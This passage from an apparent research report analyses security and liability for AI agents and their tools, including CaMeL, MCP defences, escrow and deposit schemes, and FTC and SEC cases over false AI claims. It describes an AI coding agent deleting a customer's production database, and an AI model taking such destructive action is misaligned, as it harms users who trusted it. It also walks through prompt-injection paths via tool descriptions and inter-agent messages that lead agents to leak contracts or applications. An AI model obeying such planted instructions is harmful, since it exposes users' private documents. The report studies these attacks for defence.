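CaMeL protects the planner from poisoned data but not from poisoned tool descriptions, because the planner has to read a description to know that `convert_pdf` exists and what it does. Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions, like the user's request, as trusted information in their definition of a secure agent. The orders in the instructing converter's description would therefore reach the planner, which could write them into its program.

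The rules on data might still stop the resulting email, depending on their wording. A strict rule would block it because the attacker isn't among the contract's permitted readers. But Kolluri and colleagues' rules also allow an agent to send data if it decided to do so using only trusted text. An order in a description that the system trusts would meet this condition, so the attacker would receive the contract.

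The operator could close this gap by writing the descriptions itself, or by reviewing and pinning them. CaMeL's users already have to add output formats to the descriptions, so they could review the rest of the text at the same time.

CaMeL also doesn't protect against the leaking converter. Kolluri and colleagues state that designs like this assume trustworthy tool code. The interpreter can check whether the converter may receive the contract, but not what the converter does with it afterwards. It could withhold the contract if the operator had classified the converter as a tool that sends data out, but an operator who relied on the description would have classified it as local. CaMeL therefore needs a sandbox around the tools, but a sandbox alone doesn't stop the agent from misusing a tool with legitimate access to email.

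### When one agent instructs another

An agent that treats text as data can still pass it to another agent that treats it as instructions. In one of the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent had a second agent fetch job applications from a database and a third send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had placed an instruction in the database to email the applications to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and added the attacker's email to its plan.

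The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects an instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the values. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and its completion rate on the work tasks was only 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. But it requires all the agents to follow the same rules, and an agent found through an Agent Card may not.

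### Which parts of the system have defences?

Most of the limits in this section belong in the host application, because it has access to both the model's choices and the tool calls. Existing products offer little protection there. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, April 2026) assessed 13 defences for MCP against 49 kinds of attack. It assigned each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest, and judged which defences could plausibly handle it. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

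| Part of the system | Attacks covered by the best defence | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 26% |
| Server and tool code | 50% | 24% |
| Language model | 44% | 16% |
| Host application | 38% | 14% |
| Client | 36% | 12% |
| Network connection | 50% | 8% |

The network connection is the least protected, because ten of the 13 defences cover none of the attacks on it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also list the supply chain among the gaps, although it has the highest average coverage in their figures. That average depends heavily on two products, so a company that uses neither may have little protection against supply-chain attacks.

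The percentages are rough because the researchers didn't test the defences and their tables don't fully agree. In one table, 11 of the 13 defences cover tool poisoning, which is listed under the registry, but in another, four defences score 0% for the registry. At least 12 of the 13 don't cover promotional or deceptive descriptions, the category closest to the empty converter.

### What limits can't do

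Containment still limits harm after a tool changes. If a file converter has no network access, an update can't make it upload files, even if nobody notices the new code. The update could still make it return wrong text, because that needs no extra permission.

The empty converter doesn't harm the computer, but even in the strictest sandbox it returns filler instead of the contract, and the agent may then report an invented notice period. If the user cancels too late as a result and owes another year's rent, no permission setting could have prevented the loss. Asking the user to confirm before the agent sends the cancellation could help, but only if the user opens the contract and checks the date.

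## Who pays when an advertised capability is false?

A user who cancels a lease too late because of the empty converter normally pays the extra rent. If the user paid for the converter, the seller may refund the price. Held payments, deposits, warranties and lawsuits can shift more of the loss to the seller, but only if someone can establish what the tool did, so they work better against the empty converter than against the leaking one.

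### Paying after delivery

*TessPay* (2026) points out that agents usually pay before the work is done, and it proposes paying afterward instead. With x402, a protocol for paying in advance, an agent signs a payment in digital currency and receives the service in the same exchange of messages. In the protocol's basic form, nobody can reverse the payment. That is fine for a fraction of a cent but not for a purchase the buyer may need to cancel.

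An *escrow* holds the money until the seller has delivered. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, describe one for purchases by agents:

1. The buyer's agent receives a signed offer that fixes the description, price, deadlines and refund rules.
2. The agent authorises the payment, and the money goes into a program on a blockchain.
3. The seller delivers, and an *operator* checks the evidence and releases the money.
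4. If the operator hasn't released the money by a set date, the buyer can take it back without anyone's consent.

The seller's deadline falls some time before the buyer's date, so the seller can't deliver and then find the money gone. The buyer's authorisation also contains a hash of the whole offer, which stops the seller from rewriting the description after a complaint.

The weak point is the operator's evidence of delivery, a receipt showing that the seller's own order system reported the job as done. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the seller supplied anything. The empty converter would return its filler on time and get paid, unless the buyer noticed and objected in time. All three authors work for XDC AI, the operator in their design, and they have not yet measured a working version.

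Some marketplaces pay an evaluator to judge the work. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which Xiong and colleagues found in use, clients pay into a shared escrow that later pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly run the evaluator, or register many evaluators to raise the odds that the system picks one of them. Requiring evaluators to post deposits and choosing panels of evaluators at random would make this harder. But an honest evaluator who checks only the converted text would still approve the leaking converter.

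### How large must a deposit be?

An escrow puts only the price at risk, and a seller who steals documents can gain far more than that. A deposit can be larger than the price. As with a good name, cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss exceeds the gain G. For a deposit S and a chance p of losing it, that means

> p × S > G

Suppose the seller of the leaking converter can make $50 from each of 1,000 users, or $50,000 in total. The deposit must exceed $100,000 if the chance of losing it is one half, and $5 million if the chance is 1%.

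Proposed deposits can be much smaller. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, sets the default registration deposit at 1,000 units of the currency in use. If a unit were worth a dollar and p were one half, this would deter only false claims that earn less than $500. The leaking converter would make that much from its first ten users.

The chance of losing the deposit depends on the rules. If a single proven leak costs the seller the whole deposit, and each of n users independently has a chance r of proving one, then

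> p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 1,000 users, p reaches one half when r is about 0.07%, or one user in 1,400. A deposit can therefore deter a leak that hardly anyone would notice, whereas a low rating from the one user who recorded the upload would barely change the average.

The same arithmetic also hurts honest sellers. If each of the 1,000 users had a 0.01% chance of winning an unjustified claim, an honest seller would have a 9.5% chance of losing the $100,000. The seller would have to add the expected loss, about $9.50 per user, to the price. Even without any wrong verdicts, tying up $100,000 costs $5,000 a year at 5% interest. Volunteers and small developers, who have written most MCP servers, could rarely afford this.

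### When a program judges the claim

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a system in which an agent's provider backs specific promises with a deposit (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026). Each promise is a rule that a program can check, for example that an email assistant writes only to addresses on a list. Software logs every tool call with its inputs and reported result. After each entry, the software sends the user a signed hash so that the provider can't alter the log unnoticed.

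A user who finds a violation files a claim and puts up a *bond*. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, whose program applies the rule. If the program finds a violation, the user receives a fixed payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that withholds the log or submits an altered one loses automatically.

On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Many misses occurred because the evidence, such as the user's consent, existed only in ordinary conversation. When the researchers changed the agents to record such information in fixed fields, detection rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%.

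These figures indicate how large the bond should be. Suppose the payout is $100. A user without a genuine claim would win it 6.7% of the time and otherwise lose the bond b, so filing doesn't pay if

> 0.933 × b > 0.067 × $100, so b > $7.18

A $10 bond would discourage unfounded claims and still leave a user with a genuine claim an expected gain of about $60. The calculation assumes that the program's errors are random, but it always gives the same verdict on the same log. A user who found a kind of run that the program misjudges could repeat it and file a claim each time. Users could also provoke real violations through prompt injection. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even under attack.

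The system offers little protection against dishonest tools. The log records what the converter received and returned, but not an upload made by the converter's own code. If a converter's instructions cause the agent to email a contract to a stranger, the log does record the email, but the agent's provider pays and the converter's maker loses nothing. The provider is at least easier to find than the maker, and having to pay gives it a reason to choose tools carefully. The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software correctly.

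No insurer is involved, despite the paper's title, and the reserve can run out. In the paper's example, a reserve of 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) covers ten payouts of 0.1 ether. Later claimants must wait until more money becomes available, and a provider that has decided to disappear won't add any.

### Refunds, warranties and insurance

A warranty is better evidence of quality than a claim alone, because honoring it costs the maker of an empty converter much more than the maker of a working one, though it is worth only what the seller is able and willing to pay.

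Sellers often limit how much a customer can recover in their terms. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, however expensive the mistake. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but the customer depended on his goodwill to get it.

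Ordinary insurance spreads accidental losses over many policyholders, so it would help a user whose seller made an honest mistake and couldn't pay for the damage. It is less suited to deliberate deception, since insurers generally don't cover a policyholder's own fraud. It can also make sellers less careful, because they have less to lose from a mistake unless their premiums rise with each claim.

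### Workado and Air AI

US authorities have applied existing fraud and advertising laws to AI products that allegedly didn't do what their sellers claimed. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted twelve such cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, between 2024 and August 2025.

One of the FTC's cases concerned Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The complaint also alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, although Workado claimed to have developed it using blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well.

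Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC's final order bars the company from advertising the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file a compliance report each year for four years. The agency's summary mentions no payment to customers. Still, the order puts the burden of proof on the seller before it makes a claim, as buyers of tools would want.

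PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities* reports that Air AI allegedly advertised a conversational AI that could replace human customer service staff. The company also sold licences to resell its services. The FTC sued in August 2025. According to the complaint, which DLA Piper quotes, customers had to write answers in advance for every possible question, which made the product nearly impossible to use. Some customers reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

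Air AI offered full refunds to customers who were dissatisfied or didn't earn a certain amount, typically two or three times their investment. The FTC alleges in its complaint that these guarantees persuaded many customers to buy, that some borrowed money to do so, and that the company rarely paid the refunds. If this is true, the guarantees made the deception more effective.

In March 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with a judgment of $18 million. The company and its operators can't pay that much, so they would pay $50,000, about 0.3% of the judgment. The settlement would also ban them from selling business opportunities. It takes legal effect only when a judge signs it. In the deterrence formula, S is the amount that someone can actually collect, so a deposit much smaller than $18 million, paid in advance, could have deterred more than this judgment.

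### Nate

The shopping app Nate is the subject of a criminal and a civil case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app's AI completed purchases on retail websites "without human intervention". A user who wanted sneakers only had to tap "buy", and the app would choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order.

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges instead that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the true rate and told employees to keep it secret. The April 2025 indictment charges him with securities fraud and wire fraud.

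The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed a parallel civil case. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million through false statements and that the app completed fewer purchases than he claimed. It wants him to give up his gains, pay penalties and stop serving as a company officer or director.

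None of this is proven. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the criminal court has scheduled a conference for 5 November 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). The firm describes this as the first case over AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. In 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled with the SEC over their AI claims for $225,000 and $175,000, without admitting or denying its findings.

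If the allegations are true, a test purchase would often have delivered the sneakers without showing who placed the order. The government also alleges that Saniger prioritized investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. Such special treatment of suspected testers makes remote services hard to test.

The charges concern the investors' money, not the users'. Even the investors may recover little. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on the liability of company directors, reports that Nate closed in January 2023 and returned nothing to its shareholders.

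### A free tool from an anonymous developer

In all of these cases, the people involved could be identified, and customers or investors had paid money. If an anonymous developer gives away the leaking converter, there is no payment to hold or refund, and a liability cap based on fees would be zero. Open-source licences also usually provide software "as is", without a warranty. Stealing documents can be a crime even if the tool is free, but prosecutors would first have to identify the developer.

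An honest volunteer is often easier to find, but it would be harsh to make someone pay a year's rent because a free program failed. Many volunteers would stop publishing if they faced that risk.

A deposit is the only one of these remedies that works when nobody can identify the tool's publisher. A registry could require one before listing a tool and use it to compensate victims. To avoid driving out volunteers, the registry could require deposits only for tools that can send data out.

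### When an agent makes the purchase

Agents act for people and companies, who can be sued. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that this person or company remains legally responsible for what the agent does. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues instead that courts are no use in disputes between agents because nobody can sue an agent, and that a program holding the money should act as the judge. Gong argues that a program can enforce escrow terms but can't determine whether a service was worth anything.

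On this view, a user whose agent buys the empty converter has made the purchase, so the user owes the price and should have the same claim against the seller as someone who bought it personally. By the same reasoning, a seller whose agent advertises a false capability can't blame the agent.

The user's claim is harder to prove when an agent made the purchase, because the user may never have seen the seller's description. The user has to show what the seller promised, what the agent had permission to buy and what arrived. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides part of this evidence through signed records of the user's goal and spending limit, the agent's selection and the charge. Gong proposes combining such records with the seller's identity, the quote and a delivery receipt, but notes that there is no common standard for this yet.

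The cases above also leave open whether a seller has deceived a user if only the user's agent read the false claim. Where the law requires the user to have relied on the claim, the seller could argue that the user relied on the agent instead. Courts would do better to treat the agent's reliance as the user's, since sellers could otherwise lie to agents without consequence. If the agent bought something outside its instructions, the user may have to seek compensation from the agent's provider, whose terms may limit it to a year's fees.
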